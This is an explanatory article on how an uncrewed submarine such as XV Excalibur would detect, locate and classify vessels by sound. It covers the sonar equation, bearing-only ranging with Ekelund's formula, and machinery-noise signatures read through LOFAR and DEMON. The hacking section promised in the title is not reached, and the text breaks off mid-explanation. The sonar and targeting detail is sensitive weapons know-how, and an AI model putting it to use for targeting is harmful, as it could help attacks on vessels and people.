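# How an autonomous submarine would identify and classify targets, and how hacking could compromise it

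## What an autonomous submarine is and what it would have to decide

An autonomous submarine travels under water without a crew and relies on software to do at least part of a crew's work. Navies call the largest ones extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicles, or XLUUVs. On 13 September 2026 the Royal Navy and the US Navy launched a heavyweight torpedo from one of them, the British XV Excalibur, at a test range in north-west Scotland. Neither country had done this before from an uncrewed underwater vessel, according to the official accounts in Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). The trial was part of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It settled some questions about carrying and releasing a weapon. Software would face a separate and harder problem in working out, mostly from sound, what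 a distant vessel is and whether anyone may lawfully attack it.

### The Excalibur test

Excalibur is 12 metres long and two metres across, and displaces 19 tonnes. It was built by MSubs, a Plymouth firm that specialises in automated submersibles. It has no torpedo tubes, and the torpedo it launched, a 19-foot (5.8-metre) American Mk 48, is too long for its payload bay. Military Times reported that video of the launch appears to show the torpedo leaving a cradle under the hull. The Mk 48 weighs about 3,700 pounds (1.7 tonnes), according to TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel*. That is nearly a tenth of Excalibur's displacement, and releasing that much weight at once can unbalance such a small craft, so the release was itself an engineering test.

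The US Navy claimed success in "mechanical, electrical, and software integration". Roughly, this means that the vehicle could carry and release the torpedo, that power and data passed between the two, and that the vehicle's launch software worked with the torpedo's software. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) notes that the US Navy described the weapon as an exercise torpedo and said the work centred on the interfaces between weapon and vehicle. The British government called the test a "live firing", which could suggest a warhead, but an exercise torpedo normally carries recording equipment in place of the explosive.

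Neither navy has publicly claimed that Excalibur chose a target. The published accounts describe no target and do not establish who or what gave the command to fire. The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* describes the torpedo as "fired remotely", which would mean a person sent the command over a link, but the article gives no source for the phrase. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* mentions a specialist management system on board to fire and control the weapon. Such a system could either issue the command to fire or relay one from a person.

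Even the model of torpedo is uncertain, though it matters little to what the test proved. Shephard calls it a Mk 48 Mod 4, an old variant, while The Maritime Executive identifies it as a Mod 7, the latest. The US Navy's announcement, as quoted in the press, calls it only a "Mk 48". The British government describes the weapon as a joint American and Australian development, which fits the Mod 7, but officials may have been describing the current Mk 48 in general rather than the torpedo used in the test.

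Excalibur will probably never go to war, since the Royal Navy (2025) unveiled it as a demonstrator that would not perform operational duties. The US Navy plans to continue the work on a different vehicle, the Dive-XL built by the American company Anduril, as Project CUTLASS. The planned work includes command and control and "tactical employment scenarios". Someone has to decide how targets are chosen as part of this work, which the navies have left for later.

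### Which vehicles exist

Several other countries are building or buying vehicles of this class. Australia is spending the most, with A$1.7 billion for Anduril's Ghost Shark. Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy's Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* treats this investment as a possible model for Britain. The Royal Navy is consulting companies about its own vehicle, the Type 93, and they have until 29 October to respond. Shephard's *All eyes on Royal Navy's Type 93 market engagement* expects a contest between Excalibur's builder and BAE Systems, in which the payloads may decide the winner.

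| Vehicle | Builder and country | Latest firm public milestone |
|---|---|---|
| XV Excalibur | MSubs, United Kingdom | Launched an exercise torpedo in September 2026; a demonstrator |
| Herne | BAE Systems, United Kingdom | Likely contender for the Type 93 |
| Ghost Shark | Anduril, Australia | Government announced a fleet order in September 2025, for surveillance and strike |
| Dive-XL | Anduril, United States | Chosen for Project CUTLASS, the follow-on to the Excalibur test |
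| Orca | Boeing, United States | US Navy received the first vehicle, a test craft, in December 2023; minelaying is an intended role |
| Combat vehicle demonstrator | Naval Group, France | Procurement agency announced a contract in January 2024 |
| AJX002 and HSU100 | China | Appeared in the Beijing military parade of September 2025 |

The strength of the evidence varies widely between entries. The Excalibur entry is based on a launch that two governments described in some detail. China's two vehicles were driven past on trucks, and outsiders have inferred their weapons from the vehicles' shape and size. The American and French milestones date from 2023 and 2024, so both programmes may have changed considerably since. A vehicle described as "armable" may only have a payload bay large enough to carry mines or torpedoes in principle. It would still need the kind of integration work that took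 seven months on Excalibur.

### Remote control, supervision and full autonomy

Vehicles described as "autonomous" differ greatly in how much they do without a human. Under remote control, a human operator makes each decision and the vehicle carries it out, so the communication link between them must work all the time. Under supervised autonomy, software runs the vehicle between instructions while a human watches and can step in. The link can drop out occasionally, but it must work when the human needs to intervene. Under full autonomy, the software completes a task after launch without further human input.

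These terms make more sense applied to tasks than to whole vehicles. A submarine might steer around a seamount with full autonomy, report its contacts to a supervisor, and still be unable to release a weapon until a person sends a command. Whether a navy requires that command is partly a matter of policy. Full autonomy in the use of force is older than computers. A naval mine triggered by a passing ship's magnetism or sound explodes without anyone deciding at that moment. The Mk 48 torpedo also has some autonomy. The launching vessel can steer it through a trailing wire, or it can home on a target by sound, in which case its own electronics complete the target selection.

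Excalibur's best-known trial before the torpedo launch shows how broadly the word "control" can be used. In the summer of 2025, during an exercise called Talisman Sabre, operators at a centre in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from the vehicle's home port, controlled it in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) dates this to July, while the government's *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing* (2025) gives August. The Royal Navy's statement says the trial tested communication with the vehicle while it was submerged. It does not describe the link or how much of the steering the software did, and The Maritime Executive also found it unclear what technology the navy used.

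Satellites and seabed cables carry data from Australia to Britain continuously, so the difficulty lies in the last stretch, from the surface down to the hull. An operator could have steered Excalibur turn by turn only over a fast connection, for instance through an antenna floating above the vehicle. Over a slow connection, the operator could have sent a task, such as a new course or area, and left the vehicle to carry it out. On the public evidence, the trial was somewhere between remote control and supervised autonomy, and it does not show that a deeply submerged vehicle on patrol could stay in contact with its operators.

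### Why water forces the issue

An aerial drone can send video to a pilot on another continent. A submerged vehicle cannot, because seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. For low frequencies, the depth at which a wave has lost about 63 per cent of its amplitude is

depth in metres ≈ 503 / √(σ × f)

where σ is the conductivity of the water, about 4 siemens per metre in the open ocean, and f is the frequency in hertz. Over each further stretch of the same length the wave loses the same share of what remains. At 20,000 hertz, in the band that navies use to reach submarines, the formula gives 1.8 metres. A receiver 18 metres down therefore gets about one part in 22,000 of the amplitude at the surface, which is still usable when the transmitter is powerful enough. At the 1.6 billion hertz of satellite navigation the simple formula no longer holds exactly, but the answer is about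 a centimetre.

Submarines depend on sound because it travels far better through water than radio or light, but it carries data poorly. The figures below are typical orders of magnitude, and actual rates vary with depth, noise, temperature and equipment.

| Link | Reach | Typical data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite radio, antenna above the surface | Worldwide | Thousands to millions of bits per second |
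| Very low frequency radio (3–30 kHz) | Thousands of kilometres, down to 10–20 metres' depth | Up to a few hundred bits per second, to the submarine only |
| Extremely low frequency radio (below about 100 Hz) | Thousands of kilometres, down to 100 metres or more | Less than one bit per second, to the submarine only |
| Acoustic modem, short range | About 1 kilometre | Tens of thousands of bits per second |
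| Acoustic modem, medium range | 1–10 kilometres | Hundreds to a few thousand bits per second |
| Acoustic link, long range | Tens of kilometres or more | A few to some tens of bits per second |
| Blue-green light | Tens of metres | Millions of bits per second |

Sound is also slow. It travels about 1.5 kilometres per second in water, so a question and its answer over 10 kilometres take more than 13 seconds to travel, plus the time needed to decide on the answer. An adversary may also pick up an acoustic transmission and trace it to its source. Raising a mast or a buoy to reach a satellite gives the vehicle a fast link, but only while it stays near the surface, where it risks being found.

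Slow acoustic links limit human supervision. Suppose the vehicle has recorded one minute of sound from a single underwater microphone, at 10,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample. The recording is 9.6 million bits, which would take two hours and 40 minutes to send at 1,000 bits per second. In that time, a ship moving at 15 knots would travel 74 kilometres. Compression would shorten the wait, but probably not enough at long range. A short report with a position, a label and a confidence score might need only 200 bits. At 80 bits per second, the baseline rate of NATO's acoustic messaging standard, JANUS, it would arrive in two and a half seconds plus the signal's travel time.

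A slow link may well let a person approve or forbid an attack, but it rarely lets them check the evidence. They would see what the software concluded and have little means of telling whether it was right, so the quality of the onboard recognition matters even when a human makes the final decision.

For the same physical reason, a submerged vehicle cannot receive satellite navigation signals. It has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows with time. This error also affects targeting, because it carries over into the vehicle's estimate of where everything else is. In late 2025 the British government reported a trial of an atomic clock called Tiqker on Excalibur. The clock should help a submarine stay submerged for longer without outside signals.

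### The chain of decisions

An armed XLUUV might pick up a faint noise from a 180-metre tanker sailing at 15 knots about 20 kilometres away. The tanker could be a merchant ship carrying fuel to a neutral country or a naval supply ship on its way to refuel an enemy fleet. The two can look alike and may sound alike. The vehicle and whoever commands it have to go through six steps to get from that noise to a justified decision about the ship.

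Detection means deciding whether there is a vessel in the noise. The vehicle's underwater microphones, or hydrophones, pick up waves, rain, animals and distant shipping along with the tanker's engine and propeller. Software typically measures how far part of the sound stands out from the surrounding sound and compares the result with a threshold. A false alarm occurs when the measurement crosses the threshold but no vessel is there, and a missed detection occurs when the tanker is there but the measurement stays below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. No setting eliminates both for a given sensor and method, so somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. A false alarm wastes some time on a vehicle that only gathers intelligence, but on an armed one it can start an attack on nothing or on the wrong thing.

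Once the software has detected the tanker and begun to follow it, the tanker is a contact, meaning an object that has not yet been identified. The next step is to locate it. A vehicle using passive sonar, which only listens, can usually determine the direction of a sound fairly soon. Distance, course and speed take longer to work out, and without them a commander cannot tell whether the contact is in range or is the same ship reported an hour ago.

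Classification uses machine learning to assign the contact to a type, such as tanker, fishing boat or frigate. A classifier is a program that takes in data, here a stretch of sound, and returns a label from a list, usually with a score for each. Its makers gather training data, here recordings with the correct labels, rather than writing down what a tanker sounds like. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, and the makers test it on recordings that it did not train on. For our ship it might return 0.80 for tanker, 0.15 for bulk carrier and 0.05 for frigate. The 0.80 does not mean that such answers are right 80 per cent of the time unless someone has checked the score against real outcomes. Software that does both detection and classification without a human analyst is called automatic target recognition.

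Classification also produces false alarms and misses. Labeling a merchant tanker as a frigate is a false alarm for frigates, and labeling a frigate as a tanker is a miss. A single accuracy figure may not show which error a system tends to make.

Even if the contact is correctly labelled a tanker, it could still be either version of the ship. Identification means establishing which individual ship it is, which requires information that distinguishes this tanker from others of its type. The next step is to determine its legal status, meaning whether the law of naval warfare allows an attack on this vessel at this moment. Attackers have a duty to distinguish lawful targets from protected vessels, and a vessel's status may depend on who operates it and what it is doing. The sound of a propeller contains little of this information, so a classifier could learn to recognise tankers almost perfectly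 and still not help determine whether attacking one is lawful.

The last step is deciding whether to fire. Even if the target is lawful, the commander's orders may forbid an attack, another ship may be too close, or the estimated position may be too inaccurate for the torpedo to find the right vessel.

Errors accumulate over the five judgements that come before the decision to fire. If each judgement were right 95 times in 100, and the errors were independent, all five would be right about 77 times in 100. If each were right 90 times in 100, all five would be right about 59 times. These rates are illustrative, because no navy has published real ones for such a chain. In practice, the errors would not be independent. A noisy recording that causes a wrong classification will probably cause a wrong identification too, and the two wrong answers may agree.

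## Detecting and locating a vessel by sound

Detection is a yes-or-no decision about one direction at a time. *Introduction to passive underwater detection*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats tracking, classification and location as separate, later tasks. Software needs only a measurable difference between the sound from one direction and the background to detect a vessel, but it needs enough detail to tell a tanker from a frigate to classify one, so a vehicle may follow a contact for a long time before it can classify it. Miasnikov (1994) notes in *Can Russian Strategic Submarines Survive at Sea* that a human operator who hears a submarine can also make an informed guess about its type only occasionally, when the signal is good enough to compare with earlier intelligence.

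Some designs detect and classify a vessel in a single step. *System and Method for Autonomous Joint Detection-Classification and Tracking of Acoustic Signals* (Premus, Abbot and colleagues, 2020), a patent for listening from uncrewed vehicles, describes software that adds up sound energy only at the frequencies expected from the type of vessel it is looking for. The inventors claim that this picks up weaker signals than detecting first and classifying afterwards. The software is presumably less sensitive to vessels that do not match the expected pattern.

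### Hydrophones, arrays and beams

A hydrophone turns pressure changes in the water into an electrical signal. An ordinary hydrophone hears about equally well in all directions, so a single one cannot give the direction of a sound. An array of several hydrophones at known positions can, because the sound reaches them at slightly different times. For two hydrophones in a line, the difference is

delay = d × sin θ / c

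where d is the distance between them, θ is the angle of the sound measured from the side-on direction, and c is the speed of sound, about 1,500 metres per second. With the hydrophones 10 metres apart and the sound arriving at 30 degrees, the delay is 3.3 milliseconds.

Beamforming uses these delays to listen in a chosen direction. The software shifts the signals in time so that a sound from that direction lines up across all the hydrophones, then adds them together. This strengthens sound from the chosen direction and partly cancels sound from elsewhere. The software repeats the sum with different shifts to form many beams at once, and the beam in which a sound is strongest gives its bearing, or compass direction.

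Longer arrays form narrower beams. A beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the array's length. At 100 hertz, where ships are loud, the wavelength is 15 metres, so an array 150 metres long has a beam about 6 degrees wide. An array along Excalibur's 12-metre hull would hardly distinguish one direction from another at that frequency.

Crewed submarines carry arrays in the bow and along the flanks and tow a long one on a cable, as Rogoyski and James described for the Royal Navy in *Data Processing in Passive Sonar Systems* (1993). An uncrewed vehicle can tow one too, though the drag uses battery power. Sounds from equal angles to the left and right of a straight towed array produce the same delays between its hydrophones, so the vehicle has to turn to find out which side a contact is on.

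An array also suppresses noise. Engineers measure this as array gain in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB means ten times the intensity and every 3 dB about twice. If noise comes evenly from all directions and the hydrophones are half a wavelength apart, the gain is about 10 log₁₀ N for N hydrophones. A gain of 15 dB therefore takes about 32 hydrophones, which would span more than 230 metres at 100 hertz but only about 23 metres at 1,000 hertz.

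The system that Premus and colleagues patented splits the sound into frequencies, forms directional beams, estimates the usual noise level in each and marks any sound that rises far enough above it. It then joins successive marks into a track of bearing against time. The vehicle can summarise a track, with a classification and a confidence score, in a report of 100 bytes or less, which is short enough to send over a slow acoustic link.

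### Why submarines prefer to listen

Active sonar, unlike passive sonar, sends out a pulse and calculates distance directly from the echo's travel time. An echo from a ship 10 kilometres away takes about 13 seconds to return.

However, the pulse is much easier to hear than its echo, because it travels half as far and loses no energy in reflection. *Sonar Equation Example*, a page on the underwater-sound education website DOSITS, uses a hypothetical submarine-hunting sonar that emits 220 dB. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions and the water absorbs none of it, the pulse is at 140 dB when it reaches a ship 10 kilometres away. If the ship reflects it with a target strength of 15 dB (an illustrative value), the echo returns at 75 dB. The pulse is therefore about three million times more intense at the ship than the echo is at the submarine. Other listeners nearby will probably hear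 the pulse too, and anyone who hears it can take a bearing on the submarine.

Some active sonars are harder to notice because they use long, weak signals instead of short, powerful pulses. *Estimating Intercept Range of Silent Sonar* (Salamon and Marszal, 2013) estimates that this can make the distance at which an adversary intercepts the sonar several times shorter, and in some cases more than ten times shorter. This reduces the risk of detection but does not remove it. Miasnikov expects submarines to use active sonar only in certain situations, such as before surfacing or to refine a target's position just before launching a torpedo. An armed uncrewed vehicle would face the same choice, and could reveal itself when it most needs an accurate distance to its target.

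### The passive sonar equation

Engineers estimate whether a listening vehicle will detect a vessel with the passive sonar equation:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − (noise level − array gain) − detection threshold

All the terms are in decibels. The values below are illustrative and describe no particular vehicle.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source level | Strength of the vessel's sound, referred to a distance of 1 metre | 150 dB for a loud ship, 110 dB for a quiet vessel |
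| Transmission loss | Strength lost on the way to the array | 20 log r, with r in metres |
| Noise level | Background sound at the array | 70 dB |
| Array gain | Improvement from using an array in place of one hydrophone | 15 dB |
| Detection threshold | How far the signal must exceed the remaining noise for the chosen rates of detection and false alarm | 10 dB |
| Signal excess | Margin above what detection requires | Detection if above zero |

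Source and noise levels here are in decibels relative to a pressure of one micropascal, for a band one hertz wide. Decibels in air use a different reference pressure, so these figures are not comparable with those given for the loudness of a jet engine or a concert.

The formula 20 log r describes spherical spreading. As sound moves outward it covers the surface of a growing sphere, so doubling the distance cuts the intensity to a quarter, a loss of 6 dB. In the example, array gain reduces the effective noise from 70 to 55 dB, and the signal must exceed that by 10 dB. It therefore has to arrive with at least 65 dB. A 150 dB ship can lose 85 dB on the way, which gives

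r = 10^(85/20) ≈ 17,800 metres

or about 18 kilometres. A 110 dB vessel can lose only 45 dB, which gives about 180 metres. The 40 dB between them make the loud ship detectable a hundred times farther away.

If the tanker from the earlier example emits 150 dB, its signal excess at 20 kilometres is −1 dB, which puts it just out of range. But the limit is gradual. Engineers commonly set the threshold so that a signal excess of zero means an even chance of detection, so the vehicle might well detect the tanker some of the time.

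### How loud real vessels are

Public measurements of merchant ships support the 150 dB figure and suggest that many are louder. Older measurements in *Low-Frequency Acoustic Source Levels of Large Merchant Ships* average 161 dB at 100 hertz and 167 dB at 50 hertz. Johnson, ZoBell and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and modeling source levels of commercial vessels*, recorded 13,930 ship transits in the Gulf of Mexico and found averages of about 183 dB for cargo ships and tankers. That figure is the total for all sound between 20 and 1,000 hertz, and would be about 153 dB in each hertz if the sound were spread evenly over the band.

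Navies keep the equivalent figures for modern submarines secret. Miasnikov started from published data on Second World War boats and modelled "noisy", "quiet" and "very quiet" submarines at 140, 120 and 100 dB at 30 hertz. *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (Weinberg and van der Merwe, 2025) uses 133 dB, taken from the open literature, for a conventional submarine moving at 4 knots on electric drive near the surface. The table applies the worked example's noise, array gain and threshold to all these figures. Real noise varies with frequency, so the comparison is rough.

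| Vessel | Source level | Detection range |
|---|---|---|
| Large merchant ship, average at 100 hertz | 161 dB | 63 km |
| "Noisy" submarine, model | 140 dB | 5.6 km |
| Slow conventional submarine | 133 dB | 2.5 km |
| "Quiet" submarine, model | 120 dB | 560 m |
| "Very quiet" submarine, model | 100 dB | 56 m |

Weinberg and van der Merwe considered a single hydrophone with no array gain, a noise level of 68.5 dB and a threshold of 10.9 dB. With spherical spreading, those values give a detection range of about 480 metres for their submarine. Their own model also gives a few tenths of a nautical mile, but it uses an absorption figure that looks far too high for 100 hertz, so the simpler calculation is safer to use. An array with a gain of 15 dB would extend the range to 2.7 kilometres.

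Much of the difference in noise between merchant ships and submarines is deliberate. Submarine builders balance the machinery, isolate it from the hull and shape the propeller to avoid cavitation, the formation and collapse of bubbles, which causes much of a ship's noise. Merchant owners have less reason to pay for this. Noise also depends on speed, which Johnson and colleagues found to be the best single predictor for commercial ships. A warship may be as loud as a merchant ship at high speed but far harder to hear when moving slowly.

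### What real water changes

Sound rarely travels in straight lines through the sea. Its speed depends on temperature, salinity and pressure, which change with depth, and sound bends towards layers where it travels more slowly. Some layers trap sound and form a sound channel. Sound in a channel spreads outwards but hardly up or down, so beyond a certain distance the loss in decibels grows as 10 log r, where r is the distance from the source. This is called cylindrical spreading.

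Suppose sound spreads spherically for the first kilometre and cylindrically after that. It loses 60 dB over the first kilometre, which leaves a 150 dB ship 25 dB above the level required for detection. With cylindrical spreading, sound loses that 25 dB over another factor of 316 in distance, so in principle the vehicle could detect the ship 316 kilometres away, although absorption and scattering at the surface and seabed would shorten this considerably. The 110 dB vessel is no easier to detect, because its sound drops below the required level within 180 metres, before the spreading changes. Good propagation can therefore make loud ships audible much farther away without making the quietest vessels easier to detect.

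The bending of sound also creates shadow zones that little sound reaches, where a ship a few kilometres away may be inaudible. In deep water, sound can refocus farther out in convergence zones, where Miasnikov puts the gain at 5 to 20 dB. A vehicle might hear a ship in such a zone, lose it as it comes closer, and pick it up again at short range. Under Arctic ice, repeated reflections from the rough underside increase the loss of sound over tens of kilometres. Sound that arrives by several paths at once can also mislead a classifier.

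Wind and waves also affect the result by raising the noise level. With spherical spreading, an extra 10 dB of noise cuts every range in the table to about a third. A vehicle can measure temperature as it dives and update its estimates, but it samples only the water it passes through.

### Why merchant ships dominate the picture

A vehicle that can hear a loud vessel at 18 kilometres and a quiet one at 180 metres can detect the loud one over an area 10,000 times as large. If equal numbers of both were scattered evenly over the sea, it would detect about 10,000 loud vessels for every quiet one.

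In practice, civilian ships far outnumber warships. The count by type from Interreg North Sea (2026), a European cooperation programme, averaged 1,321 ships in 2020, including 367 bulk carriers, 288 fishing vessels, 196 tankers and only 5 naval vessels. The true number of warships may be higher, because such counts often rely on radio broadcasts that identify each ship, which warships can switch off. Even if the count missed nine out of ten naval vessels, civilian ships would still greatly outnumber them.

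Loud ships can also hide quiet ones. In the worked example, the sound of a 150 dB ship 5 kilometres away reaches the array at 76 dB. If a 110 dB vessel lies in the same direction, the ship's sound becomes the noise it has to exceed, and array gain does not help because both sounds come through the same beam. The vehicle could then detect the quiet vessel only within about 16 metres, down from 180. Software can sometimes separate the two by frequency, but only if the quiet vessel has a tone that stands out.

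Almost all the vessels the submarine detects will probably be merchant or fishing vessels, and it may miss the warships it was sent to find. An absence of contacts is therefore weak evidence that no warship is near. Software that treated the loudest contact as the most important would mostly select civilian ships.

### Setting the detection threshold

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, so designers usually choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first and then maximize detections at that rate. DOSITS's *Detection Threshold for Sonar* describes this approach, which engineers call the Neyman–Pearson criterion.

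For a signal that fluctuates randomly in strength, a standard formula connects the two rates:

P(detection) = P(false alarm)^(1/(1 + S))

where S is the ratio of signal to noise as a plain number. With S equal to 10, or 10 dB, the results are as follows.

| False alarms allowed per decision | Chance of detecting the vessel |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 28% |

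If sonar software made one decision per second in each of 1,000 frequency bands on each of 100 beams, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce ten false alarms every second. To reduce this to about one a day, designers would have to lower the rate to roughly one in 10 billion. By the same formula, keeping an even chance of detection would then require a signal about 4 dB stronger, which would shorten the range for the 150 dB ship from 18 kilometres to about 11.

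Designers can avoid part of this problem by requiring a signal to persist. Noise peaks seldom appear in the same beam and frequency several times in a row, while a ship's sound usually does. Rogoyski and James described software that examines each track after detection and discards those that behave like noise. In preliminary work, a neural network did this about twice as well as rules tuned by hand. Requiring persistence causes delay, and it does not remove false contacts that last, such as steady sounds from animals or distant machinery.

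Rogoyski and James also thought that human operators were better than software at telling signals from noise, but that the volume of data would overwhelm them. Their comparison is more than 30 years old, and software has improved greatly since. But an operator on a crewed submarine can still listen to a doubtful contact, while an uncrewed vehicle has to rely on settings that someone chose before it left port.

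The vehicle may also change the threshold by itself. The patented system recalculates it from the current noise to keep the false-alarm rate constant. In rough weather the threshold rises, so the vehicle misses more vessels. Its operators may not notice, because the only sign would be fewer contacts on their screens.

### Why a bearing does not give a range

Detecting a ship gives the vehicle the ship's bearing but not its distance. Loudness is a poor guide to distance because, under spherical spreading, a 160 dB ship 10 kilometres away sounds as loud as a 150 dB ship 3.2 kilometres away. Johnson and colleagues note that even ships of similar size and type can differ by up to 10 dB at some frequencies.

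The change in bearing over time does not settle the question either. For a submarine that is not itself moving sideways, the bearing changes at a rate of

bearing rate = target's speed across the line of sight / range

A ship 5 kilometres away moving across the line of sight at 5 metres per second has a bearing rate of 0.001 radians per second, or about 3.4 degrees per minute, and so does a ship 10 kilometres away moving at 10 metres per second. If the submarine and the ship both hold a straight course at constant speed, doubling the distance and the relative speed always gives the same series of bearings. *Bearings-Only Target Motion Analysis* (2015), a textbook chapter on finding a target's position and motion from bearings, proves that in this case no number of bearings is enough to determine the range, course or speed.

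The usual solution is for the submarine to turn. Its own movement changes the bearing rate of a near target more than that of a distant one. In 1958 John Ekelund, an instructor at the US Navy's Submarine School, turned this into a simple formula, which the operations analyst Wagner calls probably the most famous method of its kind:

range = (v₂ − v₁) / (b₁ − b₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the submarine's own speeds across the line of sight before and after the turn, and b₁ and b₂ are the corresponding bearing rates. Suppose the submarine first points straight at the contact, so v₁ is zero, then turns and moves across the line of sight at 3 metres per second in the same direction as the ship.

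| | Ship at 5 km, moving at 5 m/s | Ship at 10 km, moving at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing rate before the turn | 0.0010 radians/s | 0.0010 radians/s |
| Bearing rate after the turn | 0.0004 radians/s | 0.0007 radians/s |
| Range from the formula | 3 / 0.0006 = 5,000 m | 3 / 0.0003 = 10,000 m |

The submarine needs only its own speed and the bearings to tell the two ships apart. With a range, it can also work out the ship's course and speed. In *Analysis of performance criteria for optimization based bearing only target tracking algorithms*, Sönmez and Hocaoğlu (2020) likewise explain that infinitely many possible tracks fit the bearings from the first straight leg, but only one fits after the second.

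That assumes perfect bearings, but real ones contain errors. If the second bearing rate for the distant ship is wrong by 0.0001 radians per second, about a third of a degree per minute, the formula gives 7.5 or 15 kilometres instead of 10. At half the sideways speed, the same error would give 6 or 30 kilometres. Slow vehicles therefore get less accurate range estimates unless they spend longer on each leg to measure the bearing rate more accurately, and the ship must hold its course and speed throughout. The textbook chapter gives an example in which Ekelund's formula underestimates the range by 13 per cent even with exact bearings, because it approximates each rate from two bearings taken some time apart.

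Modern software fits a whole track to many bearings and should do better than a formula designed for quick calculation, but it is hard to judge from simulations how much better. Sönmez and Hocaoğlu simulated targets 5 to 25 kilometres away, with typical bearing errors of 1 degree, and the better of their two methods placed the track within about 134 metres of the true one. But they searched only ranges within 1 kilometre of the correct one, and a submarine would not start with so close an estimate.

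Other manoeuvres can supply more information. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Recursive Total Least Squares Solution for Bearing-Only Target Motion Analysis*, improved their estimates by having the observer circle the target, but a submarine slower than a merchant ship cannot circle it. A turn by the target can also help, and *Leg-by-leg Bearings-Only Target Motion Analysis Without Observer Maneuver* (2011) gives a solution for an observer that keeps going straight. But a submarine cannot count on the target to turn, and an unexpected turn will spoil a calculation that assumes the target is on a straight course.

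A very long array can sometimes find the range without a manoeuvre, because sound from a nearby source arrives as a slightly curved wave. For a ship 10 kilometres away, the wave bends by about half a metre over a 200-metre array, but by less than 2 millimetres over a 12-metre hull. A small vehicle will therefore usually have to turn to find the range. Miasnikov notes that submarines make more noise when they manoeuvre, and a towed array bends during the turn, which blurs its beams until it straightens. The vehicle must also know its own movement accurately, since overestimating the change in its sideways speed by 10 per cent would make the range estimate 10 per cent too long.

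## Classifying a vessel by its sound

Tracking a contact gives its bearing and perhaps its rough distance, but not what kind of vessel it is. Engines, gears and propellers make noise at frequencies that depend on how the ship is built and how fast it is going. Software can measure those frequencies to rule out some types of vessel and identify others as more likely.

### Where ship noise comes from

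*From Signals to Evidence* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models ship noise as a mixture of tones at particular frequencies, noise spread over a wide range of frequencies (broadband noise), and broadband noise that rises and falls as the propeller turns. Different parts of the ship contribute to each component.

| Source | How it makes sound | What the sonar picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Cylinders fire at regular intervals and shake the hull | Tones at the firing rate and its multiples |
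| Generators and pumps | Many rotate at a constant speed | Tones that stay the same when the ship speeds up |
| Gears | Teeth mesh as the wheels turn | A tone at the number of teeth times the rotation rate |
| Shaft | Small imbalances repeat with every turn | Tones at the rotation rate and its multiples |
| Propeller | Blades pass through uneven water behind the hull, and bubbles form and collapse | Tones at the blade rate and its multiples, plus pulsing broadband noise |
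| Flow | Turbulent water runs along the hull | Broadband noise that increases with speed |

Suppose a ship's propeller shaft turns 120 times a minute, or twice a second. This produces a tone at 2 hertz. If the propeller has five blades, a blade passes any given point ten times a second:

blade rate = number of blades × shaft rate = 5 × 2 = 10 hertz

Neither tone is a pure wave, so each also has harmonics, weaker tones at whole multiples of its frequency. The shaft adds lines at 4, 6 and 8 hertz, and the blades add lines at 20, 30 and 40 hertz. The shaft's fifth harmonic is at 10 hertz, the same as the blade rate, which is one reason that line stands out. If the shaft also carries a gear with 150 teeth, they mesh 300 times a second and produce a tone at 300 hertz.

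The ship's movement changes these frequencies slightly. When a ship approaches, each sound wave has a little less distance to travel than the one before, so the waves arrive closer together. This is the Doppler effect, and for speeds far below that of sound the change is

shift = frequency × closing speed / speed of sound

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the 300 hertz line rises by 300 × 10 / 1,500, or 2 hertz. A faster engine would also raise the line, but an analyst can tell the two causes apart by comparing several lines. The table also includes a generator that hums at 60 hertz.

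| Line | Distance and speed constant | Closing at 10 m/s | Shaft turning 5% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft | 2 Hz | 2.01 Hz | 2.1 Hz |
| Blades | 10 Hz | 10.07 Hz | 10.5 Hz |
| Generator | 60 Hz | 60.4 Hz | 60 Hz |
| Gear | 300 Hz | 302 Hz | 315 Hz |

The Doppler effect shifts every line by the same 0.67 per cent, while a faster shaft does not move the generator line. If the ship passes close by and moves away at the same speed, its gear line drops from 302 to 298 hertz. Half of that difference gives the ship's speed along the line of sight, which bearings alone do not provide.

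### What analysts read from LOFAR and DEMON

Sonar analysts look for these patterns with two standard methods. The first, LOFAR (low-frequency analysis and recording), shows tones over time. The software cuts the sound into short stretches, measures the strength of each frequency in each stretch, and stacks the results into a picture. A steady tone appears as a straight line, and a ship that speeds up produces lines that bend together.

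Longer stretches separate frequencies more finely. The smallest difference the software can resolve, in hertz, is roughly one divided by the length of the stretch in seconds. Zhang and colleagues use four-second stretches, which resolve about a quarter of a hertz. Narrow frequency bands also make weak tones easier to detect, because a band a quarter of a hertz wide contains a quarter of the noise in a one-hertz band. A steady tone therefore stands out by another 6 dB. However, if a ship changes speed during a long stretch, its lines blur.

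An analyst can use a LOFAR picture to work out how fast a ship's machinery is running and sometimes how the ship is propelled. For example, many large tankers have a slow diesel engine that turns the propeller directly, without a reduction gear. A strong gear line that changes with the ship's speed would be evidence that the ship is not one of these tankers.

DEMON, short for detection of envelope modulation on noise, measures the pulsing of the propeller's broadband noise. Collapsing bubbles make a hiss whose loudness changes each time a blade passes through the slower water behind the hull. The software keeps one band of the sound, traces how its loudness rises and falls, and measures the frequencies in that trace. Zhang and colleagues keep the band from 100 to 6,000 hertz and look for pulsing at frequencies up to 64 hertz. The ship in the example would produce DEMON lines at 2 and 10 hertz,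 even though the filter has removed all sound below 100 hertz.

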